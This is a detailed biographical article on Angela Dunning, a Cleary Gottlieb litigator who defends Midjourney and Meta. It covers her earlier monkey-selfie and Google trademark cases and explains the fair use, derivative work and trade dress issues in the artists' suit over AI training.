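# Angela Dunning: career of an intellectual property litigator who defends generative AI companies

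## Education, early career and the move to Cleary Gottlieb

Angela Dunning is a California litigator who defends technology companies in disputes over copyright, trademarks and trade secrets. She is a partner in the Palo Alto office of Cleary Gottlieb Steen & Hamilton, a law firm based in New York. Two of her clients, Midjourney and Meta, develop generative AI. This is software that produces new text, images or other content after training on large numbers of existing works. Midjourney's software makes pictures from written descriptions, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, builds the Llama family of language models.

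Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers by running it over many examples, which usually involves copying them. Artists and authors have sued both companies over the copying. If they win, developers may have to license the books and pictures they train on, or pay damages for a very large number of them. If they lose, illustrators and novelists will have little power under copyright law to keep new work out of training sets. No American court had settled whether copyright law allows this copying for generative AI when artists sued Midjourney in January 2023, and Dunning has worked on the defence side since that year.

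### Copyright, trademark and the course of a lawsuit

Copyright protects original expression, such as a novel, a photograph or a computer program. It covers the particular words or image, but anyone can use the underlying ideas and facts. Authors get it automatically when they write or record something, though an American author must normally register the work with the US Copyright Office before suing over it. The owner has the exclusive right to copy the work, distribute copies and make derivative works, which are works based on the original, such as a translation.

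The US Constitution gives Congress the power to grant copyrights and patents to promote "the progress of science and useful arts", and Dunning often starts from that purpose. In Feedforward's *Balancing Risk to Reward* (2024), a podcast interview for business executives, she described copyright as an incentive that society offers human authors for its own benefit, and argued that AI furthers the same progress. An author suing Meta could cite the same clause in reply, arguing that the incentive disappears if anyone can copy the work for free.

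Trademark law protects the names, logos and other signs that buyers use to identify who made a product. It can also protect trade dress, the distinctive look of a product or its packaging, when buyers associate that look with the maker. Courts usually ask whether buyers are likely to be confused. In an interview with Bolger (2025), *Why my Midjourney AI case is one to watch*, Dunning listed the factors they weigh: how similar the two marks are, how related the goods are, how strong each mark is, and whether anyone has actually confused them. In her view, the test is the same whether a person or a machine drew the offending logo.

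Fair use is the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying, and most of the argument over AI training comes down to it. Judges weigh four factors that Congress wrote into the Copyright Act:

- the purpose and character of the use, where it helps the defendant if the use is transformative, meaning that its purpose or character differs from that of the original;
- the nature of the copied work, since a novel gets more protection than a table of facts;
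- how much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was;
- market harm, the effect of the use on the market for the original or on its value.

There is no formula for combining them. A defendant can copy a whole book and still win if the purpose is different enough and sales of the book don't suffer. The defendant has the burden of proof and must bring evidence, not just a good analogy.

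That is one reason the stage of a lawsuit matters so much. A suit begins with a complaint, and the defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, a request to end claims early. The judge grants it if the complaint states no valid case even when its facts are assumed to be true. A plaintiff who loses can often rewrite the complaint and try again, unless the judge dismisses the claim "with prejudice", which ends it for good. In discovery, the next stage, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, which a judge can make when the evidence leaves no material fact in dispute. Any remaining claims go to trial. Appeals from the federal trial courts in California go to the Ninth Circuit, where Dunning has argued several times.

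Both of her main AI cases began as putative class actions, in which plaintiffs sue on behalf of a group that the court has not yet approved as a class. Approval makes a case much more consequential, because a single judgment can then cover thousands of artists or authors who never hired a lawyer.

### From UC San Diego to a partnership at Cooley

Dunning took a BA in literature, cum laude, at the University of California, San Diego, in 1997 and a JD at UC Davis in 2000, according to Justia's *Angela L. Dunning*, an entry in an online directory of lawyers. Copyright Society's *Angela Dunning*, a speaker biography from her years at Cooley, lists an award for legal writing at Davis. She also belonged to the Order of the Coif, an honour society for law students near the top of their class, according to Hsu Untied's *Angela Dunning, Partner at Cleary Gottlieb*, the page for another podcast interview.

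Her biographies differ on her time with Gregory Hollows, a magistrate judge in the federal court for the Eastern District of California. BHBA's *Angela Dunning*, a speaker page of the Beverly Hills Bar Association, says she "clerked" for him early in her career. The Copyright Society biography says she was his extern while a student at Davis. Lawyers care about the difference because a clerkship is a paid job, usually for a year or more after graduation, while an externship is a student placement. The externship is more likely, because that account is more specific and because Cleary Gottlieb (2023), announcing her arrival, listed both her degrees but no clerkship, which a firm would seldom leave out when introducing a new litigation partner.

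The State Bar of California admitted her on 28 December 2000, according to its *Attorney Profile*. None of her published biographies gives the date she joined Cooley, a large firm long established in Silicon Valley, but Krebs (2023) reported in *Cleary Grows In Bay Area With Ex-Cooley Partner* that she had worked there for more than 20 years by October 2023. She must therefore have joined by the autumn of 2003, within three years of qualifying. It is unclear whether Cooley was her first employer as a lawyer. Her Justia entry, which dates from the middle of her time there, lists her as special counsel, a title that firms give to senior lawyers who are not partners, under Cooley's former name of Cooley Godward Kronish.

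In 2008 Dunning spent time on loan from her law firm as an assistant district attorney in San Francisco, while Kamala Harris was district attorney. According to her Copyright Society biography, she handled theft, battery and weapons charges through a programme that the firm sponsored. Stanford Law School's *Angela Dunning*, a later speaker biography, calls her a "loaner" prosecutor, while her current profile at Cleary Gottlieb mentions the post without explaining it. Law firms like these arrangements because big commercial suits tend to settle, and a litigator can go years without trying a case before a jury.

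Cooley made her a partner on 1 January 2018, one of 18 lawyers the firm elected that year. Cooley (2017) described her work more broadly than her firms have since, listing securities litigation, disputes over corporate deals and white-collar criminal matters alongside trademark, copyright and trade secrets. When Cleary announced her arrival six years later, the description no longer included the securities and criminal work but did include generative AI. In June 2025 she told Todd (2025), in *Litigators of the Week*, that she had practised copyright law for 25 years, which means she started at about the time she qualified.

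Her clients at Cooley included Google, eBay, Twitter, Playboy and the genetic testing company 23andMe. In the Ninth Circuit, she defended Google's trademark against a claim that the name had become an ordinary word, and defended the self-publishing company Blurb in a copyright suit filed on behalf of a monkey.

She also taught a course on trademark law and branding at UC Berkeley's law school in 2022. Cleary's profile lists only that year, but the Stanford and Beverly Hills biographies, both from after her move, describe her teaching in the present tense, so she has probably taught the subject more than once.

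### How Midjourney and Meta became her clients

Three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, brought the Midjourney suit in the federal court in San Francisco. They also sued Stability AI, another developer of image generators, and DeviantArt, a website where artists post their work. Cooley defended Midjourney. Justia's *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al* (2023) reproduces a minor court filing of 7 July 2023, in which both sides asked Judge William Orrick to hear the defendants' motions to dismiss in person on 19 July. Dunning signed it for Midjourney, and her name heads the list of four Cooley lawyers. This court record establishes her role in the case three months before Cleary had any reason to advertise it.

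There is no public account of why Midjourney chose Dunning. In the Feedforward interview, she talked at length about the monkey case and the risks companies run when they use AI, but did not say how Midjourney had come to her. In its 2023 announcement, Cleary mentioned the monkey case alongside the Midjourney suit and noted that lawyers often cite the monkey case in disputes over who owns AI-generated content. The artists, however, sued over the use of their own pictures, not over ownership of AI-generated content. Her work on the monkey case would therefore have shown Midjourney that she knew copyright law, but the case would have had little bearing on the company's defence.

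How Dunning came to represent Meta is better documented. Bobby Ghajar, a Cooley partner, told Todd that the firm had represented Meta for decades, had defended Facebook in its first patent suit in 2007, and later acted in its first federal jury trial. When the comedian Sarah Silverman and the authors Richard Kadrey and Christopher Golden sued Meta in July 2023 over the training of Llama, the company went back to Cooley. Dunning was a natural choice for the team because she had already co-led Meta's defence in two trademark and unfair competition cases, both of which were dismissed with prejudice.

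Dunning worked on Meta's first motion to dismiss. In an interview with Todd (2023) in *Litigators of the Week*, Ghajar named "former partner Angela Dunning" among the lawyers behind the opening brief. Another was Judd Lauter, who also appears on the Midjourney filing, which came from the same firm. The brief described training as "quintessential fair use" but put off that argument "for another day, on a more fulsome record". Fair use is ordinarily argued later because it depends on evidence that neither side has at the start. Dunning had left Cooley by the hearing in November 2023, and Ghajar argued the motion.

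### Cleary Gottlieb and its California offices

Cleary announced her arrival on 16 October 2023. In the announcement, Dunning spoke of using her experience and the firm's platform to get results for clients, but gave no reason for leaving Cooley. The firm said that she represented "several leading developers" of generative AI, but named only Midjourney, a current client, among them. It mentioned Meta only as a general client and in connection with the trademark cases.

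Dunning kept the Meta case after her move. Cooley stayed on too, so Meta now had two firms instead of one, and it later added a third, Paul Weiss. In a 2025 interview celebrating a joint victory, Ghajar said that he and Dunning had carried on "seamlessly" after she changed firms. He and his colleagues said that he and Dunning led the written briefing on summary judgment, and that Kannon Shanmugam of Paul Weiss argued it in court. Dunning was also still defending Midjourney when Bolger interviewed her in October 2025.

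The firm she joined was new to California. Cleary opened in Palo Alto in November 2021 with Heather Nyong'o, an antitrust litigator from WilmerHale, and four partners who moved from New York and Washington. Global Legal Post's *Cleary Gottlieb hires veteran antitrust litigator from WilmerHale* named Google as a longtime client that the new office would serve. The founding partners mostly handled antitrust, mergers and white-collar defence. When Cleary opened a San Francisco office in May 2022, it announced two more partners, one for tax and the other for intellectual property and technology deals (Cleary Gottlieb, 2022). Dunning had experience litigating copyright and trademark cases, which none of those hires had been brought in to do.

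Cleary took up patent litigation later still. In *Cleary California*, a profile of the Bay Area offices, Jennifer Kennedy Park, one of the partners who had moved from New York, recalled a conference at which a judge asked whose firms had a patent practice: "Every single hand in the crowd went up except us." In March 2025 Cleary hired five patent litigators from Latham & Watkins, three of them in the Bay Area. Until October 2026 it had grown in California entirely by hiring and relocating partners. *Cleary makes first-ever California partner promotions in smaller round* (Winter, 2026) reports that the firm made its first two promotions to partner there that month, of a capital markets lawyer and a mergers lawyer.

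Dunning now heads the copyright practice, according to the law firm guide Legal 500 (*Cleary Gottlieb Steen & Hamilton*). A rival guide, Chambers (*Cleary Gottlieb Steen & Hamilton LLP*), ranks her in Band 2 nationally for artificial intelligence and Band 4 in California for intellectual property. In a 2026 hiring announcement, Cleary Gottlieb called her "Chambers Band 1", which does not match those rankings. The American Lawyer's *Litigation Daily* named her a Litigator of the Week in June 2025, jointly with Ghajar and Shanmugam. In April 2026, the trade publication Managing IP named her its Copyright Practitioner of the Year for the western United States, an award that Cleary Gottlieb (2026) attributed to her work for Meta.

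## Authorship and trademarks: her cases before generative AI

Years before Midjourney hired her, Dunning defended Blurb in *Naruto v. Slater*, a case involving a monkey that raised the question of whether an animal can enforce a copyright. In the same period she won Ninth Circuit appeals for Google, in a case about its name, and for eBay, in a case about royalties on resold art.

### The monkey selfies

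In 2011 David Slater, a wildlife photographer based in Britain, visited a reserve on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, where a crested macaque pressed the shutter of his camera and took several pictures of itself. Accounts differ on how much Slater contributed. According to the lawsuit, he had left the camera unattended. In the conference slides *Recalibrating Copyright*, Dunning (2022) wrote that after days of failed attempts, Slater set up a tripod, arranged his lenses and filters, and attached a lead that let the macaques press the shutter.

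Slater put the pictures in a book he made on Blurb's website in 2014, and the book named him and his company as the copyright owners. Wikipedia published them too, arguing that nobody owned them because a macaque had pressed the shutter and animals cannot hold copyrights.

People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) argued instead that the macaque was the owner. In September 2015, PETA and the primatologist Antje Engelhardt sued Slater, his company and Blurb in the name of Naruto, a macaque Engelhardt said she had known since his birth. They sued as his "next friends", the legal term for people who sue on behalf of someone who cannot, such as a child. The case went to Judge William Orrick, who would later hear the artists' suit against Midjourney.

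Dunning signed the motion in which Blurb (2015) asked Orrick to dismiss the case. Blurb argued first that Naruto lacked constitutional standing. Federal courts can hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury that a ruling could remedy. A monkey cannot license a photograph or sell it at auction, so, in Blurb's view, it loses nothing when someone else does. Any damages would go to PETA's projects, such as preserving habitat, not to Naruto. Blurb also doubted that PETA had the right monkey, because Naruto is male, but Slater's book and PETA's own president had both described the photographer as female.

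Blurb then turned to statutory standing, which depends on whether a law gives this kind of plaintiff the right to sue under it. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a lawyer had sued on behalf of all the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises over the US Navy's sonar. The Ninth Circuit dismissed that case because none of the relevant environmental laws plainly authorized animals to sue. Blurb argued that the Copyright Act doesn't either. The act passes some of an author's rights to a "widow or widower" and to grandchildren, which monkeys cannot legally have.

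Blurb acknowledged that no court appeared to have decided whether an animal can own a copyright, but it had good legal authority on human authorship. The Copyright Office's manual listed a "photograph taken by a monkey" as an example of a work the Office would not register. In 1884 the Supreme Court had described copyright as the right of "a man" to what his own intellect produces. In 1997 the Ninth Circuit had upheld the copyright in a book supposedly containing the words of celestial beings, on the ground that humans had compiled and arranged it.

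This argument suited Blurb better than it suited Slater. If the pictures had no copyright, Blurb could not have infringed one, but Slater could not have owned one either, and Wikipedia would have been right. Blurb also had a separate defence that it had not published anything, because its customers publish their books themselves using its automated tools.

Orrick dismissed the suit in early 2016 without needing that last argument. He did not rule on constitutional standing. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Naruto v. Slater* (2016), he found that the Copyright Act did not plainly extend authorship or the right to sue to animals, and that higher courts had repeatedly referred to "persons" or "human beings" when discussing authors.

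### Absurd results and corporations

PETA appealed, and Dunning argued for Blurb before three judges in San Francisco on 12 July 2017. Courthouse News reported that she told them a ruling for Naruto would lead to absurd results. Courts would have to decide whether a monkey's offspring inherit its copyrights, and whether someone must give monkeys written notice of lawsuits involving their art. She also argued that the public would lose out, because Naruto could never grant a licence, so nobody could lawfully have published the pictures, and photographers would have less reason to try experiments like Slater's.

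PETA's lawyer, David Schwarz, replied that corporations are not human either, yet they own copyrights, and the law treats a corporation as the author when its employees create a work. He called this "a legal fiction" and said Congress had deliberately left the word "author" undefined. His reply weakens the argument from widows and grandchildren, since a corporation has neither. It is less effective on licensing, because a corporation has human officers who can sign a contract. Naruto would need a human to make every decision for him, and no law specified who that should be.

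In September 2017, Slater settled with PETA, promising a quarter of his future revenue from the photograph to charities that protect macaques, according to the ABA Journal's *Monkey has no standing to assert copyright infringement in selfie case*. PETA and the defendants, including Blurb, then asked the Ninth Circuit to dismiss the appeal and vacate Orrick's decision. Granting the request would have left no precedent from Dunning's best-known case. The judges refused and issued their opinion on 23 April 2018.

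### What the Ninth Circuit decided

In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the Ninth Circuit rejected Dunning's first argument and accepted her second. Judge Carlos Bea, writing for the majority, held that Naruto had constitutional standing because PETA's complaint alleged that he was the author and owner of the photographs and had suffered economic harm. The judges had to accept that animals can have such standing because of the whale case. Bea thought that case was wrongly decided and urged the court to reconsider it, but a three-judge panel cannot overrule an earlier panel's decision.

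Under the same precedent, Naruto lacked statutory standing, because animals can sue under a law only if Congress plainly says so, and the Copyright Act does not. Bea also cited Blurb's point about widows and grandchildren. He answered the argument about corporations by saying that the Supreme Court already treats them as "persons" and that humans form and own them.

The majority also held that PETA could not act as Naruto's next friend, because it had claimed no closer relationship with him than with any other animal and because, in any case, Congress had not authorised anyone to sue as an animal's next friend. Bea wrote that PETA seemed to use Naruto as "an unwitting pawn in its ideological goals". Judge Randy Smith agreed that the case should end but thought that without a valid next friend the court had no power to address copyright. The Animal Legal Defense Fund's *En Banc Review Requested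 in "Monkey Selfie" Copyright Case* reported a request that a larger panel rehear the appeal, but the opinion still stood when Dunning lectured on it in 2022.

The court decided only that animals cannot sue for copyright infringement. It did not decide whether an author must be human, or who, if anyone, owned the photographs. Dunning noted in her own slides that the judges never addressed the Copyright Office's human authorship rule. This matters for AI because a person who claims to own a picture made by a machine has standing to sue, so a court has to consider whether the picture has a copyright at all.

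### From monkeys to machines

Dunning spent the last part of her March 2022 talk on the case of Stephen Thaler, an AI inventor who had already put that question to the Copyright Office. In 2018 Thaler applied to register an image called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his "Creativity Machine" as the author and himself as the machine's owner, and stated that a computer algorithm had made the picture autonomously. The office refused, and upheld its decision each time he asked it to reconsider, most recently a month before her talk.

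Thaler used the argument from corporations too, describing the picture as a "work made for hire", the category that lets a company count as the author of what its employees create. Dunning's slides list the office's three answers: a machine cannot enter into a contract, the rule about hired work determines who owns a copyright, not whether one exists, and corporations consist of humans. The third answer is close to what Bea had written about Naruto.

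The slides also quoted the 1966 test that the office applied. Under it, the office considers whether a human basically created the work, with the computer as "an assisting instrument", or whether a machine conceived and executed the creative elements. The test was easy to apply in Thaler's case because he had disclaimed any human role. It is much harder to apply when an artist writes dozens of prompts and then edits the result.

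Thaler sued Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, and lost. His lawsuit produced the ruling on human authorship that Dunning's case had not. Cleary Gottlieb lists a 2025 note on the appeal, "Thaler v. Perlmutter Further Confirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright Protection", among her publications.

Dunning has continued to link the monkey case to AI. In *On Authorship, Animals, Humans, and AI* (2024), Cleary announced an interview in which Dunning discussed the case, AI authorship and the class actions over training data. According to the notes for *The AI/XR Podcast May 23rd, 2025 ft. Angela Dunning* (2025), she also drew on the case in a conversation about machine authorship and sentience (the capacity to have experiences).

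Dunning's speaker biography on a draft version of the website for TEDAI San Francisco, an AI conference, describes her as a "humanist and techno-optimist" who is working to get AI right for future generations, including the "non-human intelligences to follow".

This line is compatible with her argument in court that copyright is only for humans. Most of her argument in *Naruto* concerned the statute Congress had written, which Congress can change. One passage of Blurb's 2015 motion went further, arguing that the Constitution does not let Congress give copyrights to animals because they cannot exercise such rights and suffer no harm when humans use their work. Those reasons depend on what animals can do, so some would not apply to an AI system that could negotiate a licence and spend the fee, though the Copyright Office's rule would still exclude it. A person can also care what happens to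 non-human minds without wanting them to own copyrights. A brief presents a client's position and a speaker biography is a few friendly lines, so neither is strong evidence of what Dunning thinks the law should become.

Her other copyright appeal from this period was *Close v. Sotheby's*, in which the painter Chuck Close and others sued auction houses and eBay for unpaid royalties. The California Resale Royalty Act entitled artists to a share of the price when a later owner resold their work. Federal copyright law, however, lets the owner of a painting resell it without paying the artist again, and it overrides state laws that interfere with the rights it governs. Dunning argued for eBay in the Ninth Circuit, which upheld the dismissal of the claims against the company on that ground, according to her Stanford Law School biography.

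### When a trademark becomes generic

In March 2017, four months before the monkey argument, Dunning defended Google's trademark in its name before the same court. An owner loses a trademark if the public comes to use it mainly as the name for a type of product, whoever makes it. Lawyers call this "genericide", and it happened to aspirin, cellophane and escalator.

The dispute started in 2012, when Chris Gillespie registered 763 web addresses containing the word "google", such as googledisney.com, in less than two weeks. Google complained to an arbitration body, which transferred the addresses to the company. David Elliott, whom Gillespie later joined, then asked a federal court in Arizona to cancel the Google trademark. They argued that the trademark was no longer valid because most people say "google" to mean searching the internet, and a trademark used as a verb is generic. The court granted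 Google summary judgment.

The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in *Elliott v. Google* (2017) and found two mistakes in Elliott's argument. First, he overlooked that a word is generic only in relation to a type of product or service. "Ivory", for example, is generic for elephant tusks but is a valid trademark for soap. Elliott therefore had to show that "google" had become a name for search engines, but he had shown only that it was a name for the act of searching.

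His second mistake was to treat grammar as proof of meaning. Someone who says "I googled it" may have Google's search engine in mind, or may not care which one they used. The court had dealt with a similar question in 1982, when a restaurant that served other colas to customers who asked for "a coke" argued that the word had become generic. Using the word as a noun did not show what those customers were thinking, and the same was true of using "google" as a verb. The judges applied this reasoning to a song in which the rapper T-Pain tells listeners to google his name, and could not tell which search engine he meant.

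Elliott had the burden of proof, and his evidence was weak. The court excluded two of his three surveys because his own lawyer had designed them. In the third, more than half of 251 people used "google" as a verb when asked how they would tell a friend to search for something online. The judges were willing to assume that most of the public uses the verb to mean searching with any search engine, but this did not make "google" the common name for search engines. No competitor called its product "a google", and when people in Google's survey sorted words into brand names and common names, about 93% called "Google" a brand name.

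Goldman (2017), in *Google Gets Big Ninth Circuit Win That Its Eponymous Trademark Isn't Generic*, called the ruling a "powerful and emphatic win" for owners of well-known brands. The ruling still leaves challengers some room, because the majority said that evidence of a trademark's use as a verb can be relevant, though it is insufficient without evidence of how the public understands the word as a whole. Judge Paul Watford, who agreed with the result, wanted to leave open whether evidence of verb use could ever help decide a case. A company with a less famous name and no survey of its own might not win so easily.

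### Autodesk, Google and AI-generated infringement

Dunning is now defending Google in a case where it makes the opposite kind of argument. Autodesk, which makes the 3D animation software Maya, sued on 6 February 2026 over the name of Google's AI video tool, Flow. According to Reuters' *Google sued by Autodesk over AI-powered movie-making software* (2026), Autodesk said it had used the name since September 2022 for film and visual effects software, and that Google launched a product for the same customers in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Google Accused of Infringing 'Flow' Trademarks With AI Offering* (2026) reports that Autodesk also accuses Google of saying it had no plans to commercialise the name while applying for trademarks abroad.

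One of those applications was in Tonga, where Autodesk says filings are generally not public. US rules let a company claim the date of certain foreign applications if it files in the United States within six months. Schrader (2026), in *Google swaps Flow trademark bid for Google Flow*, reported that Google filed in Tonga a week before the launch and in the United States that November. Autodesk calls this a scheme to hide Google's plans. Google denies that motive and disputes Autodesk's account of what Google told it.

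Google's main defence is that Autodesk has no rights in the name, because "flow" is generic or merely describes the software. Its lawyers found 1,280 live trademark registrations containing the word in the two categories that Autodesk had used. They also pointed out that Autodesk had told the trademark office it first used "Autodesk Flow" commercially in October 2024, two years later than the date in its lawsuit. October 2024 is still seven months before Google's launch, so the dispute over dates may help Google less than its argument about the word "flow".

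*Elliott* could work against Google here. The court held that a registered trademark starts with a presumption of validity, which helped Google then. The trademark office registered "Autodesk Flow" in May 2026 and "Autodesk Flow Studio" in June, so Autodesk can now claim the same presumption, at least for the full names. Autodesk also says that two people at the 2026 Sundance Film Festival told one of its executives that Google's use of the name had confused them.

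Google has since abandoned its US application for "Flow" and applied for "Google Flow" instead. Autodesk asked the trademark office's board to reject the new application too. On 15 November 2026, the board paused that dispute at Google's request until a court case ends. Autodesk's lawsuit was still pending in early December.

The Autodesk case is about what a company called its AI product. In October 2025 Dunning discussed a different problem with Bolger, the use of AI to counterfeit logos and brands. She said existing trademark law covers it adequately. She argued that people could copy trademarks long before AI, and that although AI may make altered versions easier to produce, the methods of finding and stopping them should stay the same. She expected AI to help brand owners search for infringement, provided that human lawyers check the results.

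Bolger also asked whether the developer, the user or the platform should be liable. Dunning answered that anyone launching a product under a brand should have qualified lawyers check the name first, however they came up with it. Her answer does not settle what liability a developer has when its software reproduces someone else's trademark.

An American judge, Trina Thompson, has since allowed a claim of that second kind to proceed. In April 2026 she refused to dismiss most of the picture agency Getty Images' suit against Stability AI, Midjourney's co-defendant in the artists' case. Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026) reported that she found Getty had adequately alleged a likelihood of confusion. The ruling supports Dunning's view that courts can apply existing law to AI, but it is unwelcome for the developers she represents because the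 defendant, like them, built the AI system at issue.

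## Copying and artistic style: defending Midjourney

Dunning's oldest AI case is *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the artists' suit against Midjourney and other makers of image generators. After nearly four years, no court has decided whether Midjourney infringed anyone's rights. Judge William Orrick has decided only which claims the artists may try to prove. He ruled mostly for the companies in October 2023 and mostly for the artists in August 2024.

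### What the artists allege

LAION, a German non-profit, publishes datasets for training AI. One, LAION-5B, covers about five billion images from the web. According to the artists, it contains only the images' web addresses, so anyone who trains a model on it must first download the images. They say Stability AI paid LAION to gather the images and used them, without permission, to train a model called Stable Diffusion.

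Engineers train this kind of model by adding random noise to images and adjusting the model's internal numbers until it can predict the noise well enough to remove it. Over a huge number of captioned images, those numbers come to link words with shapes, colours and textures. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's description.

Orrick's *Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) summarised the original complaint, which accused Midjourney of running its product on Stable Diffusion and training its own model on some of the same images. To support the training claim, the artists relied on a remark by Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, that its data was "just a big scrape of the internet". They sued the companies for direct infringement (copying the works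 themselves) and vicarious infringement (profiting from copying by users they could have supervised). They also claimed that the companies had stripped copyright information from the pictures, exploited the artists' names and competed unfairly.

Suppose a user asks Midjourney for a horned knight in a ruined chapel in the style of Gerald Brom, a fantasy painter who joined the suit in November 2023. The picture is dark, gritty and gothic, like Brom's work, but the knight, the pose and the composition match none of his paintings. Copyright does not cover an artistic style, so under the usual test Brom would probably lose a suit over this picture alone.

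A painter could still make four arguments, all of which the artists have tried. He could object to the copies of his paintings that Midjourney made for training, if it made any. He could argue that the model itself infringes because it still contains his paintings, or that everything the model produces is a derivative work, however little it resembles the originals. Or he could leave copyright aside and argue that his style is trade dress.

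### The October 2023 order and Dunning's memo

On 30 October 2023 Orrick dismissed everything except Sarah Andersen's claim that Stability AI had copied her pictures to train Stable Diffusion. McKernan and Ortiz permanently lost their copyright claims because they had not registered their works, but Orrick let the artists rewrite most of the other dismissed claims. Ball, Lalla and colleagues noted in *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward* that he was the first federal judge to rule on a challenge to such claims at this stage, and that other courts did not have to follow his ruling.

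Apart from Holz's remark, the complaint contained no facts about any training by Midjourney. Orrick told the artists to explain whether they were suing over Midjourney's use of Stable Diffusion, its own training, or both. The companies also argued that Andersen had to list each registered picture they had copied. She had searched for her name on a website that shows what is in the LAION datasets, and Orrick thought that was enough at that stage because five billion images were involved.

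The artists also argued that Stable Diffusion was a derivative work because it contained "compressed copies" of the training images. The companies replied that nobody could compress five billion images into a working program, and that the model held only mathematical descriptions of general concepts. Orrick found the complaint unclear because it described stored copies in some places and a mathematical method for reconstructing pictures in others. He told the artists to define their terms.

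The artists weakened their claim that Midjourney's outputs were derivative works by conceding in their complaint that no output was "likely to be a close match for any specific image in the training data". The companies argued that a picture cannot be a derivative work unless it is substantially similar to the original. The artists answered that courts compare two works only when nobody can prove copying directly, and that here the companies had copied entire pictures. They cited a case about copyrighted songs played in public, in which the court saw no need for a comparison. But the audience in that case heard the songs themselves, while Midjourney's users get a new picture. Orrick found it implausible that every output drew on a copyrighted image. He also wrote that he was "not convinced" the theory could work without some similarity, and on that view the knight in the chapel is not a derivative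 work.

A week later, Dunning and Harris (2023), in *Significant Roadblocks for Plaintiffs in Generative Artificial Intelligence Lawsuit*, set out four takeaways for Cleary's clients. Lindsay Harris was an associate at the firm, and the memo states under their names that Cleary represents Midjourney. They wrote that:

- plaintiffs must prove actual copying, and using a model that someone else has trained may not count;
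- the claim that all outputs are derivative works failed partly because the outputs were not similar enough to the originals;
- Orrick was sceptical that a model could itself be a derivative work;
- general allegations are not enough for claims of vicarious infringement, removal of copyright information or misuse of a name.

The memo is mostly a fair summary, and it makes clear that the artists could try again. But it is firmer than the order on substantial similarity, which mattered to Midjourney. According to the memo, Orrick noted that the artists "must still show substantial similarity". In the order, he only doubted that they could proceed without showing it.

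### What survived in August 2024

The artists filed a new complaint that November, adding seven artists and a fourth defendant, Runway AI, which they said had helped train Stable Diffusion. They now alleged that Midjourney had trained its own models on LAION-5B and a smaller dataset, LAION-400M, and they attached pictures that Midjourney had produced when someone typed in their names. Although Orrick had warned that he would be less generous the second time, he let all the copyright infringement claims proceed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024).

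The memo's point about actual copying became much weaker. Midjourney again argued that the artists had to identify the registered works it had trained on, and Orrick again rejected the argument. He also let the claim against DeviantArt go forward, although nobody accused that company of training a model. DeviantArt had offered its users a version of Stable Diffusion, which might be enough to support the claim if the model contained copies of the artists' works.

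Much therefore depends on what the model contains. The artists quoted Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, who had said that the company compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. Two gigabytes divided among five billion images is less than half a byte per image, and a single letter of plain text normally takes a whole byte. The file cannot hold a usable copy of every image, but it could hold copies of some.

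Both sides cited the same study by the researcher Nicholas Carlini. According to DeviantArt, Carlini tested 350,000 of the images that appeared most often in the training data and got near-copies of only 109, or about one in 3,200. DeviantArt concluded that the model was very unlikely to reproduce the artists' work. The artists cited the study as evidence that a model can store pictures. Orrick declined to settle the matter without evidence, but held that storing a work as mathematics does not rule out infringement, just as a film is still the same film on videotape or disc.

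Orrick did not decide whether a model is a derivative work. Judge Vince Chhabria had rejected that theory for Meta's language models in November 2023, but Orrick thought image generators were different enough to need their own evidence. The artists want the court to order the destruction of infringing copies, which could include Midjourney's model if it counts as a copy.

The memo was more accurate about similarity. Orrick wrote that similarity might still be a hurdle for some of the artists' theories, depending on how the products work. But he called the companies' usual precedents on similarity "unhelpful", because the artists alleged that the models used their pictures in training and again in operation. The memo was most accurate about the claims over copyright information, which Orrick dismissed with prejudice because no output was identical to any of the artists' works. The new complaint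 no longer accused Midjourney of vicarious copyright infringement, and it replaced the claims about misuse of names with claims under trademark law.

Matthew Butterick, one of the artists' lawyers, wrote of the ruling in *The end of the beginning*, "No, this doesn't mean we win." The ruling let the artists start collecting evidence, after a pause of more than 18 months.

### Can a style be trade dress?

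Five of the artists, including Andersen, Ortiz and Brom, brought the trademark claims against Midjourney alone. Holz had posted a list of about 4,700 artists on Discord, the chat service where people use Midjourney, and promoted it as a guide to the styles the software could produce. In their false endorsement claim, the artists said the list, along with pictures using their names in Midjourney's online showcase, would make buyers think they had endorsed the product.

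The plaintiffs also claimed vicarious trade dress infringement, arguing that Midjourney profits when users make pictures with an artist's distinctive look. Dunning's profile at Cleary lists a "trade secret" claim in this case. This is evidently a mistake, since the full list of claims against Midjourney in Orrick's order includes trade dress but not trade secrets.

To win, each artist must define the look and show that buyers associate it with them. The complaint describes Brom's look as "gritty, dark, fantasy images" in traditional paint, combining classical realism with gothic and counterculture elements. Midjourney objected that descriptions like this were far too broad and would give the artists a monopoly on common ways of drawing. It also cited a leading treatise, according to which courts have almost always refused to protect an artist's style as a trademark.

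Orrick agreed that nobody owns "gritty fantasy paintings". He let the claim proceed because the artists had alleged more than the descriptions. They also cited the list of names, the showcase, and CLIP, a component that connects words to images, which they described as a database of trade dress. He said the objection about style could not be decided without a full record.

In her October 2025 interview with Bolger, Dunning called this claim "one to watch". She said there are "significant hurdles" to protecting an art style as trade dress, and that letting artists "lock up exclusive rights" to a style would affect how art develops. The artists' own complaint gives her some support, since it describes Ortiz's style as a mixture of classical realism and impressionism, neither of which Ortiz invented. Trademark rights also have no fixed end, so a style could stay protected long after the copyright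 in the paintings expired.

The artists say each of them wants to protect a particular combination of recurring elements that buyers recognise, not a genre. They seek that protection against a company that used their names to advertise imitations. Trade dress law would seldom stop a painter who learns from Brom and signs the canvas with their own name, because buyers would know who made it.

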